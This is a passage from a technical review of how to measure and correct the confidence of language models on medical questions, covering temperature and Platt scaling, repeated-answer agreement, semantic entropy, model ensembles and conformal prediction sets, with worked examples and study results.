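Using one temperature for all questions also changes their ranking by confidence very little. With two options it can't change the ranking, because the larger probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and every gap shrinks by the same factor. With four options, some questions can swap places. For example, an answer at 0.60 whose three rivals share the rest equally initially ranks above an answer at 0.55 with a single rival at 0.45. At $T = 2$ the first falls to 0.41 and the second to 0.53, so their order reverses. These swaps can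 move the AUROC slightly in either direction, but they add no information about which answers are wrong.

Scaling can still make a ranking easier to read. GPT-4o's best confidence cut-off on MedQA in 2024 was so close to 1 that it rounded to 100%. In a two-option question, $T = 3$ would turn confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 into 0.82 and 0.96, which a doctor can tell apart.

### From image classifiers to chat models

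Temperature scaling became popular through a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which mostly concerned image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a fitted temperature reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which fits over 10,000 parameters for 100 categories, overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 0.255. When the researchers fitted a separate multiplier for each category, the multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that the networks' main fault was the overall scale of their scores. Temperature scaling was less effective on text, where it reduced the ECE on newsgroup posts from 0.080 to 0.041 but didn't help on Reuters news, where the ECE was already below 0.01.

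Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used the same kind of multiplier in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

Guo and colleagues explained the overconfidence by noting that a large network eventually gets nearly all its training examples right, after which training can reduce the error measure only by raising confidence. Calibration gets much worse when a base model is trained further into a chat model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "preference collapse". If 70 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, preference training tends to push the model's preference for A well beyond 70%. On exam questions, the model then similarly puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Stated confidence also suffers.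 *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the reply.

A single temperature can repair some of this damage. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a preference-trained assistant on several tasks. According to the paper, more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't undo.

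*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each on 22,267 factual questions, and that most of their mistakes had low probabilities. After further training, many mistakes had probabilities of 0.95 or more, and the ECE of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264. A higher temperature would lower the average confidence. But where right and wrong answers now have similar logits, it would lower their probabilities about equally, so a low probability still wouldn't help identify mistakes as it did in the base models.

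### Does it work on medical questions?

In the most direct medical test, Mariya removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error on English and Arabic exam questions with a single temperature. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) reports smaller gains on biomedical text classification. BioMistral, a biomedical model, needed temperatures between 1.25 and 1.67, and its ECE fell by a factor of 1.1 to 2.3. An instruction-tuned comparison model needed 2.2 to 4.6, and its ECE fell by a factor of 2.7 to 4.2. With only 200 examples, the smallest of these gains could be noise.

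The same paper shows that calibration depends on how one computes the probability of a label with several tokens. Adding up the tokens' log probabilities and averaging them gave opposite rankings of the two models' calibration. The researchers fitted temperatures only for the sums, so a hospital that used averages would have to fit its own temperatures.

The choice of calibration questions matters even more. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models on a mix of exam questions that included MedMCQA. They fitted the temperature either on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, or on exam questions like the test questions.

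| Model | Original ECE | T from general data | T from similar exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions worked well on all four models, but the one fitted on general data left two of them worse calibrated than they were without correction. Applying a published temperature to a different kind of question carries the same risk.

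A single temperature fitted across a whole hospital can hide miscalibration within specialties. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.94 on every question in two equally common specialties, but is right 85% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence to about 0.72 in both. The overall ECE would be near zero, yet the confidence would be about 12 points too low in the first specialty and 12 points too high in the second. This is a realistic worry, because the calibration of the six models that Boie and colleagues tested on MedMCQA differed greatly by subject.

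Moving to another hospital or scanner can have a similar effect. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested image models that detect diabetic eye disease. After temperature scaling, their ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the original data, but on an outside dataset they were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of confidence. Temperature scaling of language models also assumes that new inputs resemble those used for calibration.

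Temperature scaling can make a highly accurate model overconfident. If the model answers every calibration question correctly, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which raises its confidence to 100% on every answer. A model that is right 94.7% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on a set of 30 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that the correction can never increase confidence. A larger calibration set is better still, though it takes more expert time.

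### Hidden probabilities, reasoning and long answers

A hospital can apply temperature scaling with log probabilities from an API, without the raw logits, because raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by $T$. But the leading companies now mostly withhold log probabilities too, which leaves only the confidence expressed in the model's written answer to correct.

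Even with full access, temperature scaling does little for a model that reasons before it answers. The final answer letter can have a probability of 0.99 whether the possible chains of reasoning all agree or split evenly between two diagnoses, and any temperature gives both cases the same confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary training on text should produce calibrated answers when the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, a condition that a chain of reasoning can break.

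Long written answers are also difficult to calibrate, because most of the tokens in a paragraph about a diagnosis are grammar and filler, and only a few carry the diagnosis. A temperature fitted on all the tokens mainly reflects the filler. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one temperature fitted on general replies reduced the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270.

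Raising the temperature while a model writes can also have the odd effect of making the whole text more predictable, as Mattei and Loureiro showed in a toy model. At low temperatures the model almost always generated a first token that left the second uncertain, but at higher temperatures it more often generated one whose continuation was nearly fixed.

However, a single temperature can help with free text if researchers fit it for the task. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) samples several answers to each question and measures how often they agree in meaning. Fitting the temperature improved the calibration and discrimination of this measure. Discrimination can improve here because the temperature changes which answers the model generates, and therefore how much they differ in meaning.

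### A different temperature for each task or token

Xie and colleagues responded to the weak result on MMLU by training a small extra layer that chooses a temperature for each token from the model's internal state, which reduced the ECE to 0.125. A varying temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence much more than a global one can, and the new ranking may be better or worse. With Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, the varying temperature gave a slightly lower ECE than the fixed one (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), so it may have made the confidence scores less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

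In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) predict one temperature for each task. They train an extra network on several tasks with known answers, and it can then predict the temperature for a new task from the questions alone. They found that one temperature for the whole task calibrated models better than a separate one for each question. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues, whose single temperature came from unrelated data and was therefore a weak baseline.

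Calibration methods that need no labels are attractive in medicine, where experts must write and check each label. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, adjust the temperature until the assistant's confidence matches that of a better-calibrated base model. They use only questions on which the two models agree, because otherwise the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. With Gemma-3-12B as the base model, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. The method still needs the assistant's token probabilities. Using a base model's confidence also seems to work less well for reasoning models. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it did much worse than checking how often repeated answers agreed.

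The alternative is to retrain the model, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-Tulu on labelled questions and reached an ECE of 0.024, against 0.113 for temperature scaling. When Jin, Wang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, repeated the comparison on a similar mixture of questions, the retrained model had an ECE of 0.241, against 0.022 for temperature scaling. Retraining can also change the answers. Training Mistral-7B on general data with their own method reduced its ECE from 0.335 to 0.082, but also reduced its accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

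### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Two older methods can recalibrate any score, including stated confidence. They need only a list of past answers, each with its score and a record of whether it was right. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits a multiplier $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $q$ is the corrected probability. When confidence is stated as a percentage, $s$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score is the special case where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a step function that never decreases as the score increases. The height of each step is the accuracy of the answers whose scores fall within it.

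Platt scaling's shift matters for stated confidence. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol was right only 41% of the time when its stated confidence was between 80% and 90%. No temperature can turn 85% into 41%, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number always leaves a probability above 50%. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -2.1$ makes that correction and also turns 98% into about 86%, roughly the model's accuracy on answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. A stated confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so one must cap it first or use isotonic regression.

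*A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* compared three calibration methods on an image classifier that detects a skin parasite on microscope slides. The ECE was 0.120 before calibration. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.023 and Platt scaling to 0.046, but temperature scaling raised it to 0.156. The classifier had missed 12% of the infected slides and raised no false alarms, so its scores probably needed a shift, which temperature scaling cannot provide.

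Platt scaling's low ECE was misleading, though. About 94% of the test slides were infected, and after the correction every slide scored above 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have labelled every healthy slide infected. The AUROC was still 0.983, which means a higher cut-off could have separated most of the healthy slides from the infected ones. A clinic where infection is less common would need to recalibrate the scores on its own slides.

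Isotonic regression usually needs more labelled answers than Platt scaling because it can more easily fit noise. It can also give different scores the same corrected value, and in the parasite study this lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.978. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keeps the scores in the same order. It could make GPT-4o's stated confidence on MedQA much better calibrated, but the AUROC would still be 0.70, and a reviewer would have to check just as many answers to find the same errors.

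## Do repeated answers or several models give a better signal?

Unlike recalibrating a confidence score, asking the same model again or asking other models can add information about which answers are wrong. Both approaches need only the written answers, so they also work with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

### Counting repeated answers

Sample consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree. A researcher asks a model the same question several times, with the generation temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and takes the most common answer as the result. If a model answers the chlamydia question ten times and picks chlamydia seven times, syphilis twice and lupus once, the confidence score for chlamydia is 0.7.

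For a reasoning model, the share of runs that give an answer approximates that answer's overall probability across the possible chains of reasoning, which the final letter's token probability does not show. The approximation is rough. If the true probability is 0.7, the share from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.14, so a result of 0.6 or 0.8 would be unsurprising. Runs can also all agree by chance. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all five of five runs 59% of the time.

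The share of agreeing runs ignores how the other runs divide. Entropy takes this into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that give answer $k$. The split of 7, 2 and 1 gives an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. For ten runs, entropy ranges from 0 when all the answers are identical to 2.30 when they all differ. If the other three runs had all chosen syphilis, agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because only two diagnoses would remain.

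Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps detect errors only if its answers can vary. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on 1,272 MedQA questions. Agreement among three runs with step-by-step reasoning had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.71 for detecting errors. When the prompt asked only for the option letter, the AUROC was close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.54, probably because the models nearly always repeated the same letter. Agreement among five runs with reasoning was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78. Taking the most common of the five answers also raised accuracy, from 67% to 72% for the weakest model and from 91% to 92% for the strongest.

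*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, an early Google study of medical question answering, used agreement among 41 runs of Flan-PaLM per MedQA question as a measure of confidence. Withholding the 45% of answers with the least agreement brought accuracy on the remaining questions to 82.5%.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting free-text answers requires a rule for when two of them are the same. A program that compared only the wording would treat "chlamydia", "chlamydial infection" and "infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*" as three different answers. Semantic entropy counts meanings instead. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

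1. Sample several answers to the question (five in that study).
2. Use a smaller language model to check whether each answer implies the other, and group those that do.
3. Apply the entropy formula to the groups' shares.

Ten free-text answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one again have an entropy of 0.80 nats. On multiple-choice questions the option letters are the groups, so the second step, grouping the answers, is unnecessary.

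The two-way check is strict enough to put "chlamydial urethritis" and "urethritis" into different groups, because only the first implies the other. This is sensible if the choice of antibiotic depends on the organism, but it exaggerates the disagreement if the doctor only wants to know whether the urethra is inflamed.

Semantic entropy can work well on biomedical questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 on the BioASQ question set, against 0.790 for a score based on the model's own probability that its answer was true. Testoni and Calixto found semantic entropy the strongest score overall in their comparison of ten models. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Models often learn these misconceptions from their training text and repeat them with little variation.

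Lists of possible diagnoses need a different calculation. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from several runs, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If every run returned the same three diagnoses, each group would hold a third of the diagnoses and the entropy would be high, even though the runs agreed completely. It would be better to compare whole lists, or only the first diagnosis on each.

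### Diagnosis and treatment without answer options

The three kinds of score behave differently when a model has to write its own answer. In one comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered 418 MedQA questions without options, 200 published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 new cases inspired by hospital patients. Physicians graded the answers. For sample consistency, each model answered every question 15 times, and GPT-4 counted the answers that matched the most common one. As an alternative, the researchers measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning.

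Sample consistency had the highest AUROC in six of eight comparisons. Stated confidence did better for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probability did better for Llama 2 on treatment. The sample-consistency figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of several versions for each model, chosen after the fact.

| Model | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, treatment |
|---|---|---|
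| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Treatment was usually harder, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right while the answer key accepts only one. Token probability was less reliable than in the multiple-choice study by Bentegeac and colleagues. There was no answer letter to score, so the researchers had to use the average or minimum probability over all the answer's tokens.

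Embedding similarity ranked answers best (AUROC 0.68 to 0.79), but its values clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, far above the models' accuracy. GPT-4's counts ranked answers slightly less well (0.66 to 0.74) but matched accuracy more closely. A hospital with graded past cases could recalibrate the embedding scores using Platt scaling or isotonic regression, but the counts are the safer choice for a hospital without such cases.

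### Newer models on ultrasound cases

The advantage of repeated answers is less consistent in newer models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each case had images, a short history and five answer options. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

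Han and colleagues also calculated a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs give the same answer with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They used the highest-scoring answer as the result.

| Model | Accuracy (vote of 20) | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, agreement | ECE, hybrid |
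|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

Repeated answers helped Gemini 3 Pro greatly, since its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. They added little for GPT-5. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the confidence stated in a single run did better than either score based on 20 runs. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's hybrid score runs from 0.668 to 0.866.

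The hybrid score looks promising, but Han and colleagues devised it on the same cases they used to test it. Its better calibration is also partly automatic, because multiplying the agreement by a number no greater than 1 can never raise it. This helps when a model is overconfident but would make calibration worse for an underconfident model.

GPT-4o repeated its answers about as consistently as Gemini 3 Pro did but was right much less often, so an answer that a model gives consistently can still be wrong.

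### When every answer repeats the same mistake

Sample consistency cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens by having Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer each question eight times.

| Questions | All eight answers agree | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
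| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, unanimous answers were therefore correct 21% of the time. Stronger models should make fewer unanimous errors on these questions, but greater ability doesn't always make agreement more informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports similar overconfidence in o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models on clinical problems, using scores based on repeated answers.

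One remedy for unanimous errors is to show the model evidence against its answer. Wang and colleagues had the model search for such evidence, then gave it the retrieved documents and let it answer eight more times. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong and in only 3.3% to 5.5% where it was right, so most of the unanimous errors remained. On MedQA, irrelevant documents changed just 1% of the wrong answers, so the content of the evidence mattered.

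### Asking several models

A different model may not share the first one's mistake. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. At least two are right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

so a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and all three wrong only 0.8% of the time. Even if they all chose the same wrong option whenever they failed together, a unanimous answer would be right 98% of the time.

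If the three models always make the same errors, the majority vote stays at 80% accuracy, and unanimity doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Voting can even reduce accuracy. Suppose exactly two models make the same mistake on 30% of the questions, split equally among the three possible pairs, and all three are right on the rest. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

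Different models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models both get a question wrong and it has three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed well above this rate when both were wrong, and that two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Using models from different developers should therefore help, but three leading models may provide much less information than three independent opinions.

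*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses shared failures to set an upper limit on accuracy, since no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right when every model is wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed together 5.2% of the time, so even a perfect selector could not exceed 94.8% accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal found medical questions that all twelve models in their main comparison missed, so the limit applies in medicine too. A majority vote will usually fall short of the limit because it needs more than one model to be right.

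Agreement between different models can still be a better signal than agreement among copies of one model. On 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions, Nguyen and colleagues compared three copies of Qwen3-32B with a panel of Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three copies were unanimous but wrong on 14.6% of all questions, and the mixed panel on 5.4%. But the mixed panel was unanimous much less often (40% against 72%), and its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.681 against 0.654). Much of the disagreement probably came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose individual answers were right less than half the time.

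A hospital could accept only answers with strong agreement and send the rest to a doctor. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* that, on questions about clinical notes, very strict voting rules made the remaining answers much more trustworthy, with a relatively modest drop in the number of answers given.

Counting the votes before the models confer is important because discussion can make their agreement a weaker signal. Nguyen and colleagues also had three copies of a model answer separately, read a summary of one another's reasoning and vote again. On MedQA, the AUROC of their agreement fell from between 0.67 and 0.69 to between 0.54 and 0.57. Across the two question sets, when only one copy had the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. The discussion mainly removed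 disagreement that could have warned of errors, and final accuracy was almost the same as for a simple majority of the first votes.

### Separating disagreement from doubt

As with several versions of one model, the total uncertainty of a panel of different models splits into doubt within each model and disagreement between them. For $M$ equally weighted models with probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ over the possible answers, the disagreement is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

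$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

In the example below, two panels of three models choose between chlamydia and syphilis.

| Probabilities of chlamydia | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within models | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

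Both panels give an average of 60%. In the first, every model gives an uncertain answer. In the second, two models give chlamydia the higher probability and one gives syphilis a much higher probability, so a doctor might want to read the third model's reasoning. Models with zero divergence can still be wrong, since they may all be missing the same information.

In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation*, Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025) use this kind of measure to decide which models to combine. Their method, MUSE, collects ten yes-or-no answers from each of several models and turns them into probabilities. One version starts with the most confident prediction and adds others in order of confidence. After reaching a minimum number of predictions, it stops when the next one would raise the disagreement by more than a set amount. It then averages the selected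 predictions.

The MUSE tests used hospital records from the MIMIC database. In the table, AUROC measures how well the predictions rank patients who had the outcome above those who did not. The MUSE figures are for the version without weighting.

| Outcome | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, MUSE | ECE, plain average | ECE, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 3 days or more | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
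| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.033 | 0.350 |
| Death in hospital | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Kruse and colleagues conclude that MUSE improves both prediction and calibration. But MUSE was worse calibrated than a plain average on all three outcomes, and far worse on stays of a week or more. It ranked patients better than the plain average on the two length-of-stay outcomes, though an AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak. The figures for the three-day outcome need checking, because the plain average's Brier score of 0.41 is hard to reconcile with its ECE of 0.07.

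The evidence for ensembles is stronger when researchers train the models themselves. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict ten outcomes from patient records at Stanford. Averaging five networks trained with different random seeds and settings lowered the ECE for all ten outcomes. It fell from 0.258 to 0.166 for long hospital stays and from 0.321 to 0.199 for anemia. The largest improvement, from 0.486 to 0.018 for low platelet counts, is probably misleading because the single network seems not to have learned the task. Its scores are almost exactly what it would get by giving every patient a 50% risk.

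Chen and colleagues then pooled five answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used the entropy of the ten answers to predict whether the response was right. This worked better than using either model's five answers alone on nine of the ten outcomes. For high potassium, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.847. But the pooled predictions of the outcomes themselves were very poor for several blood tests. Their AUROC was 0.255 for high potassium and 0.204 for anemia, which means they tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Values this low suggest that the models misinterpreted the task or that the labels were reversed. Each group of outcomes also had only 100 test records.

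### The cost of extra calls

Scores based on repetition multiply the time and tokens needed for every answer. In the ultrasound study, one GPT-5 run took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens per case, while 20 runs took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. Twenty runs of Gemini 3 Pro took 18 minutes and 178,000 tokens. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results, which would halve the time and tokens. Sending the requests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens.

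Semantic entropy requires comparing the answers as well as generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 comparisons, though a small model can do these with little compute. MUSE with four language models needs 40 calls per patient. Combining the five small networks in Chen and colleagues' study takes much less compute, because they all use the same processed version of the patient's record.

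Many of these calls can be skipped on easy questions. Nguyen and colleagues' system normally makes nine calls per question. Stopping when the first three answers agreed reduced the average to between 4.5 and 7.0 calls and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Another check used only two short calls, asking Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B for one letter each. Disagreement between the two letters predicted errors in the system's final MedQA answers with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, about as well as the first three votes did.

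## What does conformal prediction guarantee on a multiple-choice question?

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers to each question. On average, these sets contain the right answer at least as often as the user specifies, for example 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are badly calibrated. It requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable.

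The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any finished model. It needs a set of questions with known answers that played no part in the model's training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes down to three steps on a multiple-choice question:

1. Score each of the $n$ calibration questions by one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, $s_i = 1 - p_{i,a_i}$. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
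2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question $x$, keep every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, and a hospital accepts an error rate of 20%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.58. An option therefore stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.42.

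| Probabilities of the four options | Options in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | The first |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | The first two |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | None |

The top row uses the probabilities from the chlamydia example, so the set contains only chlamydia. The set in the bottom row is empty, so it cannot include the correct answer, and this is the question where a doctor would most want a shortlist. A hospital could show the most likely option instead of an empty set, which can only raise coverage.

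A stricter target makes the sets larger. With an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 9, the threshold is 0.83, and options with a probability of at least 0.17 stay in the set. The bottom question then gets three options, while the other two sets don't change. With an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the procedure has to return every option on every question. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration questions for an error rate of 5%, and at least 99 for an error rate of 1%.

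### Why the guarantee holds

The proof only requires ranking the scores. The new question also has a score, which is one minus the model's probability for the right answer, but nobody knows that score yet. The set contains the right answer exactly when this score is no higher than the threshold.

In the example, the new score can fall in ten places: below all nine calibration scores, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all. Under exchangeability, the new question is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest score, the lowest or any other rank, so each place has a probability of one in ten. Eight of the ten places are below 0.58, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 80%. In general,

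$$P\bigl(a_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\bigr) = P\bigl(s_{n+1} \le s_{(k)}\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The extra 1 in $n+1$ counts the new question itself, and rounding $k$ up stops the fraction from falling below the target. This assumes that no two scores are equal, but ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage also can't exceed the target by more than $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 calibration questions.

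The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. If the probabilities were random numbers, the sets would be random selections of options, and they would need to contain 3.6 of the four options on average to reach 90% coverage. A bad model therefore produces sets that are valid but nearly useless. Mariya found coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings tested, including those with the Jais model, which answered only 31% of the Arabic questions correctly.

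Very accurate models create a different problem. If a model gets 94.7% of MedQA right, sets with a 90% target will omit the right answer more often than the model's top answer is wrong. In the extra misses, the right answer is the model's top answer but doesn't meet the threshold, so the set must be empty. A 99% target would avoid this but make the sets sensitive to errors in the answer key. If 2% of the keys were wrong and the model gave those keyed answers almost no probability, the threshold would rise to nearly 1, and most sets would contain almost every option.

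### The first tests on language models

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) report what is, to their knowledge, the first use of the method with language models on classification tasks. They gave LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model, questions from 16 MMLU subjects and averaged its option probabilities over ten prompts. They randomly split each subject's questions in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. Coverage met the 90% target in every subject, but the prediction sets were large.

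| Subject | Average options, 90% target | Average options, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Random selection | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last row, added for comparison, shows how many options a random selection would need. At the 90% target, the sets for the medical subjects were only 0.2 to 0.4 options smaller than that. A doctor would learn little from them except that LLaMA-13B was unsure. The sets were generally smaller in subjects where the model was more accurate, so current models should do much better.

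Set size can also serve as a confidence signal. When the set had only one option, the model's top answer was right much more often than usual. Kumar and colleagues suggest sending questions with large sets to a person. They also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which violates exchangeability. In one case coverage fell to about 83%, though coverage changed less between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

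### A score that adapts to the question

Researchers often use the name LAC, after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", for the score of one minus an option's probability. LAC applies the same cut-off to every question. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) argue in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that this treats easy and hard questions unevenly. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, you could build the smallest shortlist with at least a 90% chance of containing the correct answer by adding options, most likely first, until their probabilities totalled at least 90%. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shortlist would contain the first two options.

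Real probabilities are not exactly right, so Romano and colleagues use calibration questions to decide at what total to stop. Their method later became known as adaptive prediction sets, or APS. In its simplest form, the score of an option $y$ is the combined probability of that option and all the more likely ones:

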